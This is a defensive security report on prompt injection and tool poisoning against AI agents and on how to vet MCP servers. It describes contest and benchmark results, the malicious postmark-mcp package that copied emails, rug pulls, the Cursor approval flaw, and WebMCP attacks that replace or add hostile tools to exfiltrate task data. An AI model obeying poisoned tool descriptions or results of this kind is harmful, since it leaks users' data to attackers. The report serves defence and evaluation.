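The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contest, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

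Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. For the version in Anthropic's card of September 2026, it chose 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models, and it used 37 scenarios covering tool use, coding and graphical interfaces. Against Claude Fable 5.1, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent on graphical interfaces, 0.3 per cent in coding and 0.0 per cent in tool use.

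Those figures favour tools, and they come from tests with the same source of attacks, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic had switched off its defences against prompt injection but left on its ordinary safety classifiers, which pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers did so in under 10 per cent of runs for both tool use and graphical interfaces, so this probably doesn't explain the gap.

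The benchmark uses different scenarios for each setting, which may explain the difference. The tasks on graphical interfaces may have been easier to attack for reasons unrelated to clicking. The contest also placed hostile text in outside content such as emails and documents, rather than in tool descriptions, so a score of 0.0 per cent for tool use is no evidence that Fable 5.1 resists hostile tool descriptions.

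The results of Anthropic's other tests are less clear-cut. In the table, the benchmark figures are the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, while the other percentages are shares of all attempts.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection defences | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, tool use | Fixed attacks from contests | 15 | 0.0% | No figure |
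| Benchmark, coding | Fixed attacks from contests | 15 | 0.3% | No figure |
| Benchmark, graphical interface | Fixed attacks from contests | 15 | 4.1% | No figure |
| Coding | Automated, trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | A stronger version of the same attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | Automated, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
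| Browser | Professional testers' attacks, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Graphical interfaces look more dangerous than coding on the benchmark, but far less dangerous when the attackers are automated. Part of the reason is that another model often answered in place of Fable 5.1. In the first automated coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

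Claude Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison because it passed no requests to another model in that test. With extended reasoning on, the first automated attacker succeeded in 0.3 per cent of its coding attempts against Sonnet 5, and the stronger one in 19.47 per cent. The success rate for graphical interfaces was 2.25 per cent. Whether Sonnet 5 was safer in coding than in graphical interfaces therefore depended on which attacker Gray Swan used. Coding is also an imperfect stand-in for narrow tools, because a coding agent may have access to a command line.

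The tests also used different defences. In the coding and graphical-interface tests, Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, it added both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Some of the improvement in the browser test may therefore come from blocking actions after an attack has misled the model.

Even the same benchmark changes over time. In July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts, The Decoder reported. The September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began including requests passed to older models.

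Earlier results looked more decisive, but they may not be a controlled comparison. In February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. On a graphical interface with extended reasoning, they succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. VentureBeat described this as moving the same attack from one setting to the other, but in the September card, at least, Anthropic's coding and graphical-interface tests use different scenarios and attackers optimised separately for each.

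Figures for OpenAI's and Google's models also don't show whether tool calls are safer than browsing. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) says OpenAI reported that the model resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect injections, but this single figure doesn't separate tool use from browsing. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions tests in realistic browsing and office settings. The Anthropic card gives a Gray Swan result of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, but this figure also combines the settings. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

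No controlled comparison of tool calls and page interaction appears to exist. Researchers could run one by building an online shop with both interfaces and giving the same model the same tasks in each. They would put the same review containing a prompt injection in the tool's results and on the page, allow the same number of attempts, and keep the safeguards fixed. They would also have to record what each misled agent did, because placing an order is more serious than adding a wrong item to a basket.

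For now, the reason to prefer a narrow tool is that it limits what an agent can do with it, and a buyer can check that limit by examining the tool's permitted arguments and code. If a shop offers tools for only part of a task, the host can give the agent those tools without a browser and leave the payment page to the user.

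## Vetting a tool server before connecting it

A server's descriptions can reach the model as soon as a host connects to it, so a reviewer has to read them first. A full review also covers who publishes the server, what its code does and what access it requests. Software can do part of this work, but two tests published in 2026 show that human review is still needed. A simple scanner missed more than half of the attack scenarios in its test. A method that also analyzed the tools' code missed few attacks but wrongly flagged about one in eight harmless tools.

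A hostile server can do harm through its code or its tool descriptions, and a check for one can easily miss the other. Harmful code does damage when it runs, regardless of how the model interprets the description, while a poisoned description works by influencing the model and can accompany harmless code. For example, the code of the calculator that misdirected Thursday's minutes only had to add numbers correctly. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists tool poisoning (MCP03) and software supply chain tampering (MCP04) separately in the beta version of its *MCP Top 10*. Its definition of tool poisoning also covers compromised tools and their outputs, so a product advertised as protecting against MCP03 may not examine descriptions at all.

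### Who publishes the server

The best-documented malicious server is `postmark-mcp`, a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. Postmark is a service for sending email, and the code for its genuine MCP server was on GitHub. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied that code and published it on npm under the same name. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address at their own domain. The security company Koi found the line after its automated monitoring flagged a change in the package's behaviour and its researchers read the code.

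The harmful version came out on 17 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Koi reported it on a Thursday, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, and OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious software, has an entry from early the next day, 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation, so the harmful version was probably available for about eight days at most. Deleting it from npm did not remove copies already installed, which kept copying emails until someone removed them.

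The package took whatever its users sent, which could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. Koi acknowledges that its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is a guess. The estimate assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, which sells secure email services, reports 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the software.

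A reviewer who judged the developer by reputation might well have approved the package. Koi found that the developer used a real name, had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects and had published 15 harmless earlier versions. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, which would mean all 15 versions were released within two days.

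A reviewer could have kept the copy out more simply by starting from Postmark's official documentation instead of an npm search. Postmark says it had not published its server on npm before the incident, and it tells customers to avoid any package that claims to be from Postmark but does not appear in that documentation.

Starting from the supplier's documentation does not help if an attacker has put harmful code in the supplier's own package. OSV (2025) lists three versions of `@postman/postman-mcp-server` as malicious. The package is under the name of the software company Postman. The November 2025 entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud, an attack that compromised packages from several prominent npm publishers. A reviewer therefore has to approve a specific version as well as the publisher.

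Public registries, where users find servers, offered little assurance about them in mid-2025, when Li and Gao collected data on 67,057 servers from six registries. Anyone could publish a server, and four of the registries were only indexes that required a link to files stored elsewhere. On one of those four, mcp.so, 6.75 per cent of the links did not work.

A working link could also lead to the wrong person. When someone deletes or renames a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to claim the old name while the registry still lists the server under it. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their accounts, leaving the names open to anyone, and another 304 that relied on the old name of a renamed account. They also found five working access tokens that server owners had pasted into public examples. A stranger could have used these tokens to change the owners' code. When Li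 and Gao repeated the search after reporting the problem, only one token remained, and it had expired.

Names were an equally poor guide on npm. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in an addition such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6 per cent of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many were presumably honest projects for the same service, but a user could not tell the official one by name.

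### What the descriptions and schemas say

A reviewer needs the server's complete reply to `tools/list`, including the description of each argument. The host's settings page may not show all of this, since some hosts show only a server's name, status and a switch. Glama's *Evaluating MCP Servers for Security Risks* suggests running the server in a sandbox, isolated from the user's files and accounts, and requesting its tool list there before connecting it to a host.

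For each sentence in a tool's description, the reviewer can ask whether it helps the model use this server's own tools. For example, a calculator's description doesn't need to mention email addresses.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested how much of this reading a program could do. Their scanner flagged a description if it matched patterns typical of instructions, contained encoded text or was longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

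The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4 per cent) and flagged 9 of the 125 benign descriptions (7.2 per cent). The check for instructions caught all 20 rejected scenarios. The check for encoded text caught none, and the length check caught only two, both already caught by the instruction check. The 500-character limit, which Chrome also suggests for WebMCP tools, therefore added nothing to detection here.

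Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server, for example to direct the model to that tool instead. As with Li and Gao's mail server, a rule against mentioning other tools would reject useful directions.

No description scanner could have caught some of the 25 missed scenarios, because the hostile text arrived by another route, such as a tool's results. The 44.4 per cent detection rate therefore understates how well the scanner handled descriptions alone. However, the scenarios used published techniques that nobody had adapted to this scanner. An attacker who could test a description against it first would probably evade it more often.

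### What the code does

Reading a server's code is the direct way to find something like the extra line in `postmark-mcp`. It can also reveal honest mistakes that an attacker could exploit through a misled agent. Li and Gao's tool MCPInspect, which applies the existing code scanner Semgrep to MCP servers, found exploitable flaws in 833 servers listed on four registries. One charting server passed an argument supplied by the model straight to a function that runs it as code. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed the flaws in 37.

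Comparing a tool's description with its code can also expose poisoning, because a poisoned description may contain instructions unrelated to what the tool does. Song, Dai and Tao (2026) automated this comparison in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*. A language model first reads the tool's code, including any helper functions, and summarises what it does. The model then checks whether the summary matches the description. For the calculator in the earlier example, the summary would say that the tool adds two numbers, and nothing in it would match the description's instruction about email addresses.

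The researchers tested the method on 503 tools, of which 126 were benign and 377 had attacks from existing collections inserted into their descriptions. With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, it classified 93.8 per cent correctly. It missed 3.5 per cent of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7 per cent of the benign ones. (The paper's count of individual errors, 16 missed attacks and 15 false alarms, gives slightly different rates of 4.2 and 11.9 per cent.)

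Accuracy is a flattering measure on this collection, since a program that called every tool poisoned would score 75 per cent. The researchers compared their method with four kinds of detector that read only the description:

- *LLM-Based Detection* asks a language model whether the text contains an injection. It caught every attack but also flagged 91.3 per cent of the benign tools, for an accuracy of 77.1 per cent.
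- *PromptArmor* also uses a language model, and normally removes any instructions it finds. It was right 54.1 per cent of the time.
- *DataSentinel* uses a model trained to detect injections, by checking whether a text stops it from completing a known task. The small version scored 47.5 per cent and the large one 43.5 per cent.
- *The perplexity filter* looks for text that a language model finds improbable. It flagged none of the poisoned tools and scored 14.3 per cent.

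Song and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only the new method had access to the code. Still, it suggests that the code contains useful evidence that the other detectors lacked. The result also depended heavily on which model did the checking. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1 per cent, but Phi-4 wrongly flagged 31.0 per cent of benign tools, and Vicuna-7B, an older model, was right only 23.1 per cent of the time.

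Fourteen of the 15 false alarms came from tools whose code did less than described, often because the benchmark used simplified code. Real servers might cause fewer of these alarms. In two of the missed attacks, the poisoned description disrupted the checking model, which then gave no usable verdict. A reviewer should look more closely at any tool for which the check returns no usable verdict.

Song and colleagues assume that the reviewer can read the code and that the code is benign. The method therefore can't check a remote server that reveals only its tool definitions. The test also doesn't show that the method would have caught `postmark-mcp`, where the fault was in the code and the attacker didn't need to change the description. A tool that openly describes a harmful function would also pass, because its description and code agree.

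### What a flag is worth

Detection rates alone don't tell a reviewer how likely a flagged tool is to be poisoned. That also depends on how common poisoned tools are. If *p* is the share of tools that are poisoned, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of honest tools that it flags by mistake, then:

**share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

As an illustration, say 1 tool in 1,000 is poisoned and Shaikh and Montaruli's rates apply to individual tools, although their 44.4 per cent counts scenarios. Among 100,000 tools, the scanner would flag about 44 of the 100 poisoned ones and miss the other 56. It would also flag 7.2 per cent of the 99,900 unpoisoned tools, or about 7,190, so someone would have to examine some 7,200 flagged tools to find the 44.

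The table applies the same assumption to the other detectors. The last column is a calculation from their error rates, not a test result.

| Detector | Poisoned tools missed | Honest tools flagged | Correct flags per 100,000 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner (Shaikh and Montaruli) | 55.6% | 7.2% | 44 of about 7,200 |
| Description compared with code (Song and colleagues) | 3.5% | 12.7% | 97 of about 12,800 |
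| LLM-Based Detection | 0.0% | 91.3% | 100 of about 91,300 |
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% | 39 of about 1,600 |
| DataSentinel, small | 65.3% | 14.3% | 35 of about 14,300 |
| DataSentinel, large | 75.1% | 0.8% | 25 of about 820 |
| Perplexity filter | 100.0% | 0.0% | No flags |

The large version of DataSentinel had one of the lowest accuracy scores in the test, but about 1 in 33 of its flags would be right, against 1 in 132 for the comparison with code, because it raises far fewer false alarms. That advantage is uncertain, since its false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent represents a single tool out of 126 benign ones. Still, a buyer who compares products on accuracy alone could choose the wrong one for a large collection of mostly benign tools.

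A clean result is also more informative from some detectors than from others. A tool that passes the pattern scanner still has about a 1 in 1,670 chance of being poisoned, not much better than the initial assumption of 1 in 1,000. For a tool that passes the comparison with code, the chance is about 1 in 25,000, provided the code isn't deceptive and the attacks resemble those in the test. The comparison is therefore more useful for ruling out poisoning than for identifying it.

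False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company that wants to connect 40 tools than for a registry, which may have tens of thousands to check. The pattern scanner would wrongly flag about three of the 40 tools, and the comparison with code about five, and a person could read all 40 descriptions anyway.

A flag is also more likely to be right when the tool is already suspect, so checking the publisher first makes the scanner's output easier to interpret. If 1 in 10 tools were poisoned among packages that imitate a well-known service and come from unknown publishers, about 41 per cent of the pattern scanner's flags on these tools would be right.

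The share of tools that are poisoned is unknown, but Li and Gao's survey gives some idea. MCPInspect extracted about 31,000 tools, including some duplicates, from four registries, and a keyword filter found suspicious descriptions on 18 servers. Most were demonstrations, such as a server made deliberately vulnerable for teaching. On five, the developers had directed the model to another tool, apparently without realising that this could cause confusion. Deliberately hostile descriptions may therefore have been rarer than 1 in 1,000 in mid-2025. If so, an even larger share of flags would be wrong. However, a keyword filter can miss carefully written attacks, and the survey is more than a year old.

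### What access the server wants

The reviewer should compare the access a server requests with the job it does. A calculator needs no access to files, passwords or the network, while a tide service needs the network but not the user's mailbox. If the publisher cannot explain why the server requests more access than its job seems to need, the reviewer can refuse it without proving that it is hostile.

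Even a legitimate server may request more access than it needs. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of the GitHub server gave it access to all their public and private repositories. A misled agent could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. A credential limited to the repository the agent needed would have prevented this.

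The NSA advises organisations to run servers locally when they can, especially for private data. This keeps the data in house and usually makes the code available for inspection. But a local server runs on the organisation's own machines, so a malicious one can do more damage unless its access is restricted. A remote server cannot read local files by itself, but the reviewer may be unable to see its code, and its operator can change that code without anyone installing an update.

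### Who checks by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that handles the exchange between models and tools. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of 11 frameworks and found that all passed tool descriptions to the model without checking their content. None offered a length limit or a list of approved descriptions. Checking would take little computing time, since the frameworks request the tool list at most once per session.

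The researchers then filed five disclosures with four organisations. All five organisations' replies, counting LangChain's two separately, were rejections, but the reasons differed.

When the maintainers of the protocol's own software kit received a report about rug pulls, they replied that hosts protect users by reviewing tool calls, and that a notification the attacker controls can't protect them. They are right about the notification, since a hostile server can withhold it. Reviewing calls can stop harm whatever its cause, but only if the reviewer recognises a bad call, and a changed email address is easy to miss.

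LangChain, a widely used framework, received two reports. It answered the first by saying that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This position is defensible, because a library that silently blocked descriptions would break benign tools. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would have blocked 7.2 per cent of the benign descriptions in their test. A library could still warn the developer without blocking anything.

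The second report was about a LangChain function that did not check arguments against the tool's schema for any MCP tool. LangChain said this was intended. A developer who relies on a schema to limit what an agent can do, such as the shop's limit of five items per call, therefore has to make sure another part of the system enforces that limit.

Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, its agent framework, because an attacker would already have to control the server, and AutoGen's documentation says that servers are trusted. (AutoGen is separate from AG2, the related framework the researchers tested.) The software company deepset took a similar view of its framework, Haystack. It expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service, and it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

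The argument that a connected server is trusted by definition is strongest for local servers. Someone who installs one has already let its author run code on the machine, so the author may not need a poisoned description to steal files. The argument is weaker for remote servers. A remote calculator ordinarily receives only the numbers the agent sends it, so the user has no reason to expect that its author could influence their email through a poisoned description.

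Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody at any layer of the system accepts responsibility for tool poisoning. Each vendor said someone else should deal with it. Unless a developer knows that a particular host or framework checks tool descriptions, the safe assumption is that whoever connects the server has to check them.

### What official guidance asks for

Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide for customers to applying OWASP's entry on tool poisoning, recommends using a model to scan all tool descriptions before deployment and keeping a registry of approved tools. This is consistent with Microsoft's reply about AutoGen, because if a framework trusts every connected server, its users must check servers before connecting them.

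OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) covers the wider process, including how to find servers safely, who approves them and how to give them as little access as possible. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises the guide in three principles: understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour, and keep monitoring it while it runs.

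LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells tools for assessing AI systems, lists controls for MCP03 that go further. Suppliers would digitally sign their tool definitions, and agents would verify the signatures before using the definitions. An organisation would also keep approved definitions in a registry that nobody can alter, with separation of duties, which usually means that the person who proposes an entry can't also approve it. A signature shows who supplied a definition and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the definition is safe, because a hostile supplier can sign a poisoned description too.

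The NSA's advice focuses on software management. It recommends choosing servers that are still maintained, because developers have abandoned many popular ones, and putting them through the organisation's strictest code audit. It also recommends caution about letting agents discover new tools while they work, unless the organisation can verify where the tools come from or check that the agent is authorised to use them. Otherwise, a host that adds servers during a task would bypass the admission check.

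None of this advice is binding, and each organisation has to decide for itself what would make it reject a server. The NSA suggests that organisations keep an inventory of the servers and tools they accept, recording each one's version, update history and any known security concerns. When OSV listed the three malicious versions of Postman's server, an organisation with such an inventory could have quickly checked whether it was running one.

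Employees can also connect servers without asking anyone. OWASP calls these "shadow MCP servers" and gives them their own entry in its list. It notes that developers and researchers often set them up for experiments with default passwords or loose permissions. The NSA recommends scanning the organisation's network for them regularly. Some change ports, so a single scan can miss them.

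## Keeping an approved tool list from changing unnoticed

A review covers the tool definitions a server supplied at the time, but the server can change them the next day. If the user has given per-tool approval, which is granted once and covers the tool's later calls, the agent may keep using the tool under a description that nobody has read. A change that makes a tool harmful after approval is called a rug pull, as in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration.

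Software packages carry the same risk, but users can lock the version they install. Anyone who had locked `postmark-mcp` to an earlier version would not have received the harmful line. Users of a remote MCP server have no version to lock. If its operator edits a description, the next reply to `tools/list` contains the new text. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, describes a wallpaper tool whose provider later makes it search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The provider leaves the name and version number unchanged, so nothing prompts the host to request approval again.

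Changes are frequent, and nearly all are presumably harmless. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports six weeks of tracking the connectors (connected outside services) available in the two assistants. On average, one changed every nine minutes, or about 6,700 changes in total. Some added a tool or new instructions for the model, and others gave a connector write access. PromptArmor, a company that shares its name with the detector described earlier, offers to track such changes for customers, so it has an interest in the number being large.

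### Pinning, step by step

With pinning, the host compares each definition it receives with the one somebody approved. The maintainers of the protocol's own software kit rejected a report about rug pulls and left protection to hosts, so a developer who builds on the kit has to add the comparison. It works like this:

1. On approval, the host requests the full tool list and rewrites each definition in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no incidental spacing. Without this step, two identical definitions could produce different fingerprints.
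2. The host computes a fingerprint of the name, description and input schema, including the description of each argument. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any character of the text changes. The host stores it with the server's address and the full text.
3. Each time it fetches the list, the host repeats the calculation and compares the results. A tool with no stored fingerprint is new and needs its own approval.
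4. If two fingerprints differ, the host keeps the new definition away from the model, and either blocks the tool or asks the reviewer again.
5. The host shows the reviewer the old and new text together, and replaces the stored fingerprint only if the reviewer accepts the change.

Blocking calls to the changed tool in step 4 would not be enough, because shadowing works even if that tool never runs. The host has to make the comparison before the tool's text enters the model's context.

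Take the tide server from the start of this report. Its author decides that "port" is a better word than "harbour" and edits the description:

```diff
- "description": "Look up high and low water at a harbour."
+ "description": "Look up high and low water at a port."
```

The two fingerprints have nothing visible in common, and they would look just as different if the author had added a paragraph about where to send email. A warning that reports only a changed fingerprint therefore doesn't show the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer can see the two lines, they can accept the edit in seconds.

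The fingerprint should also include the annotations and the display title. A host may use a "read-only" label to decide whether to ask the user before a call, so a server that adds the label could stop the host from asking without changing the description. The host also needs to pin the tool list separately for each account, or at least for each set of permissions, because an administrator's list may legitimately differ from an employee's.

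### What pinning misses

Pinning keeps a tool's definition as it was when approved, so it doesn't help if the definition was already poisoned. If the calculator that misdirected Thursday's minutes had the instruction in its description from the start, it would pass every later comparison with the approved version.

Pinning also doesn't cover what happens when a tool runs. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, ChatGPT locks an app's tool list at submission but still sends all calls to the developer's live server. The developer can change the code behind an approved definition at any time, and can put new text in the results. For a local server, an organisation can partly prevent this by locking the package to a reviewed version and checking that the installed files match it. For a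 remote server, it has to rely on the operator or limit what the tool receives.

The last problem is that people who get many harmless alarms learn to click "accept". Suppose a company uses 200 tools, each of which changes six times a year, and one change in a thousand is hostile. Its reviewer gets 1,200 alarms a year, or about 23 a week, and only about one of the 1,200 is for a hostile change. It helps to send the alarms to one person who knows the tools, instead of to every employee who uses them. Accepting small edits automatically would be a mistake, because a hostile change can be as small as replacing one email address with another.

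### Signed and versioned definitions

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) would have each provider sign its tool definitions with a private key. The host checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. Each definition also includes a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, and any change to the definition requires a new signed version.

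In Bhatt and colleagues' procedure, the host then compares the definition with the version it last approved. If the version number is higher, the host asks for approval again. If the number is the same but the fingerprint is different, the host logs possible tampering and also asks again. An older version may mean that someone is bringing back a definition with a known fault, and the organisation decides in advance whether to allow it, warn or block. In a variant, an identity service that the host already trusts issues a token tied to one version of a tool and its permissions, and can later revoke the token.

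Signatures protect better than pinning alone against an outsider who takes over a server but doesn't have the provider's key. Pinning would also detect the outsider's change, but a reviewer might approve it as an ordinary update. Signatures also help on first contact, when the host has no stored fingerprint to compare against.

They do much less against a provider who turns hostile, since that provider can sign the new version too. The wallpaper example is even harder to catch because the provider changed only the code on its server, so the definition, version and signature would all still match. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a fingerprint of the formal specification of the tool's programming interface, but a tool can start reading extra files without any change to that specification. Bhatt and colleagues also use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonating a trusted tool, so their argument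 that signatures defeat it doesn't apply to hidden instructions.

Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but the paper contains no experiments. The obstacles they list include managing the keys, designing approval requests that people will understand, and persuading both providers and hosts to adopt the scheme. By contrast, a single host can start pinning without anyone else's agreement.

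### What current hosts do

ChatGPT's business workspaces come closest to the procedure above. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the workspace keeps a "frozen" snapshot of a server's tools and inputs once an administrator approves it. Later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, refreshing the list compares the old and new versions of changed actions and leaves new actions switched off. Calls may fail if the live server no longer matches the snapshot, although compatible changes, such as a new optional argument, may still work.

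The weak point is that OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when an app needs review, and a user whose call fails isn't prompted to tell them. An attempted rug pull could look like a broken tool, and an administrator hurrying to fix it might accept the new definitions without reading the comparison.

OpenAI applies a looser rule to the public directory of plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. According to *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published plugin's server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If the checks flag a change to an existing tool, the directory keeps using the approved definition until the developer fixes the problem or wins an appeal. New tools stay unavailable until approved. This appears to replace a stricter practice, because a reply in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* had told the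 developer jbrodriguez to submit a new version for review after changing a single tool description. Under the daily scans, a revised description can reach users without anyone having read it, and the scanners that researchers have tested miss many attacks.

Claude Code adopts changes more readily. When a server reports that its tools have changed, Claude Code fetches the updated list during the session, and Anthropic does not describe any new approval step. If the connection that carries these notices keeps closing, Claude Code may wait about six hours before reopening it and use the old list in the meantime. This delay results from network problems and offers no protection. According to Zapier, whose MCP server connects agents to other applications, the Claude desktop application refreshes its list within a few hours or on restart.

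Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, asks users to trust a server based on its configuration, meaning the command that starts a local server or the address of a remote one. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* says that users must confirm their trust when they add a server or change its configuration, unless they start it directly from the configuration file. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* adds that once a user trusts a whole project, servers configured in it can start without a separate prompt, so the user should check them first, including changes made by colleagues. A check on the configuration would not detect a remote server rewriting all its tool descriptions while keeping the same address.

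Microsoft (2025) announced a stricter rule for Windows. To appear in the Windows 11 registry of MCP servers, a server would need signed code, and its tool definitions could not change while it was running. Changes would then presumably have to arrive as software updates, which an organisation can hold back and inspect. Microsoft's documentation for the registry still carries a warning about prerelease software, so a buyer should check which of the 2025 requirements are in force.

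Cursor, which Zapier now lists as Grok Build, stores a copy of each server's tool list. According to a reply in *MCP server regression*, a thread on Cursor's forum, this is deliberate, and the editor fetches the list again when the server sends a change notice. The stored copy can delay a rug pull, but the server can end the delay at any time by sending that notice.

### The approval flaw in Cursor

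In 2025, Cursor asked for approval once and then attached it to the wrong thing. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that the editor remembered only the name of a server in a project's configuration file. It did not check whether the command listed under that name was still the one the user had approved. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.)

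Programmers often share such a file through a code repository. Someone with permission to edit the repository could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer without asking, every time they opened the project. An attacker could also edit the file on the victim's own machine, according to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). The flaw received a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

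Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention it, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval request.

Although the attack did not involve a tool description or mislead a model, hosts can easily make the same mistake with descriptions. A host that records only that the user approved `add` has the same flaw as one that records only a server's name. It needs to tie the approval to the content the user approved. Cursor's fix does this for the configuration file but does not address what happens when an approved server changes its descriptions.

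### Tools that change while a web page is open

On a WebMCP page, the tool list can change without the site's owner doing anything. The attacker in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* controls a script that the site loads from another company, for example to show advertisements. The script runs as part of the site's own page, so Chrome's restrictions on embedded pages don't address it. It can add tools and remove or replace the site's tools. The attacker wants the agent to call the hostile tool and pass it data from the task, preferably while the task still seems to go well.

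The researchers gave three models four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, paying for a shopping basket and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the hostile tool and task data reached the attacker. "Task completed" is the share of runs in which the agent also finished the user's task.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Task completed |
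|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one of the site's tools | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Claim a tool's name before the site does | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Add a tool with a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combine the two approaches | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Replacing a tool worked almost every time because the model called the correct tool name and had no sign that it now led to someone else's code. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did no worse on average against name-claiming and only slightly worse against replacement. The replacement tools usually stalled the task, which might alert a user, but the researchers attribute this to their own simple design. An attacker could probably keep the task going by returning a plausible result.

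The evidence that replacement works partway through a session is weaker than it looks in the table. In a separate timing test, replacement succeeded every time before the agent started and never at three later points. The researchers conclude that the swap has to come before the first call to the tool, but two of those later points also came before that call, after the agent had fetched its list. A simpler explanation would fit these results, that the swap has to come before the agent reads the list, but it would make the 94 per cent in the main experiment hard to explain. Misleading descriptions did work later on, though their success rate fell from 82 per cent when the tool appeared early to 62 per cent after the agent had handled sensitive data and 28 per cent just before the final step.

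Another test changed one part of a tool's definition at a time. Marking the hostile tool as read-only, with no misleading description, led to success rates of 60 to 100 per cent. But the neutral comparison used a different tool name, and names alone had an effect elsewhere in the study, so this result is not a strong reason to fingerprint annotations. In the larger set of tests, a tool that relied on the read-only label succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

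The researchers tried two defences. One tied each tool name to the origin that registered it (roughly, the website the tool came from) and rejected a second tool with the same name from a different origin. The other limited which arguments a third-party tool could receive. With the defence that matched each attack in place, the success rate of every attack in the table fell to zero. No data reached the attacker, but agents still called the target tool in most attempts, so the defences did not make the models harder to mislead.

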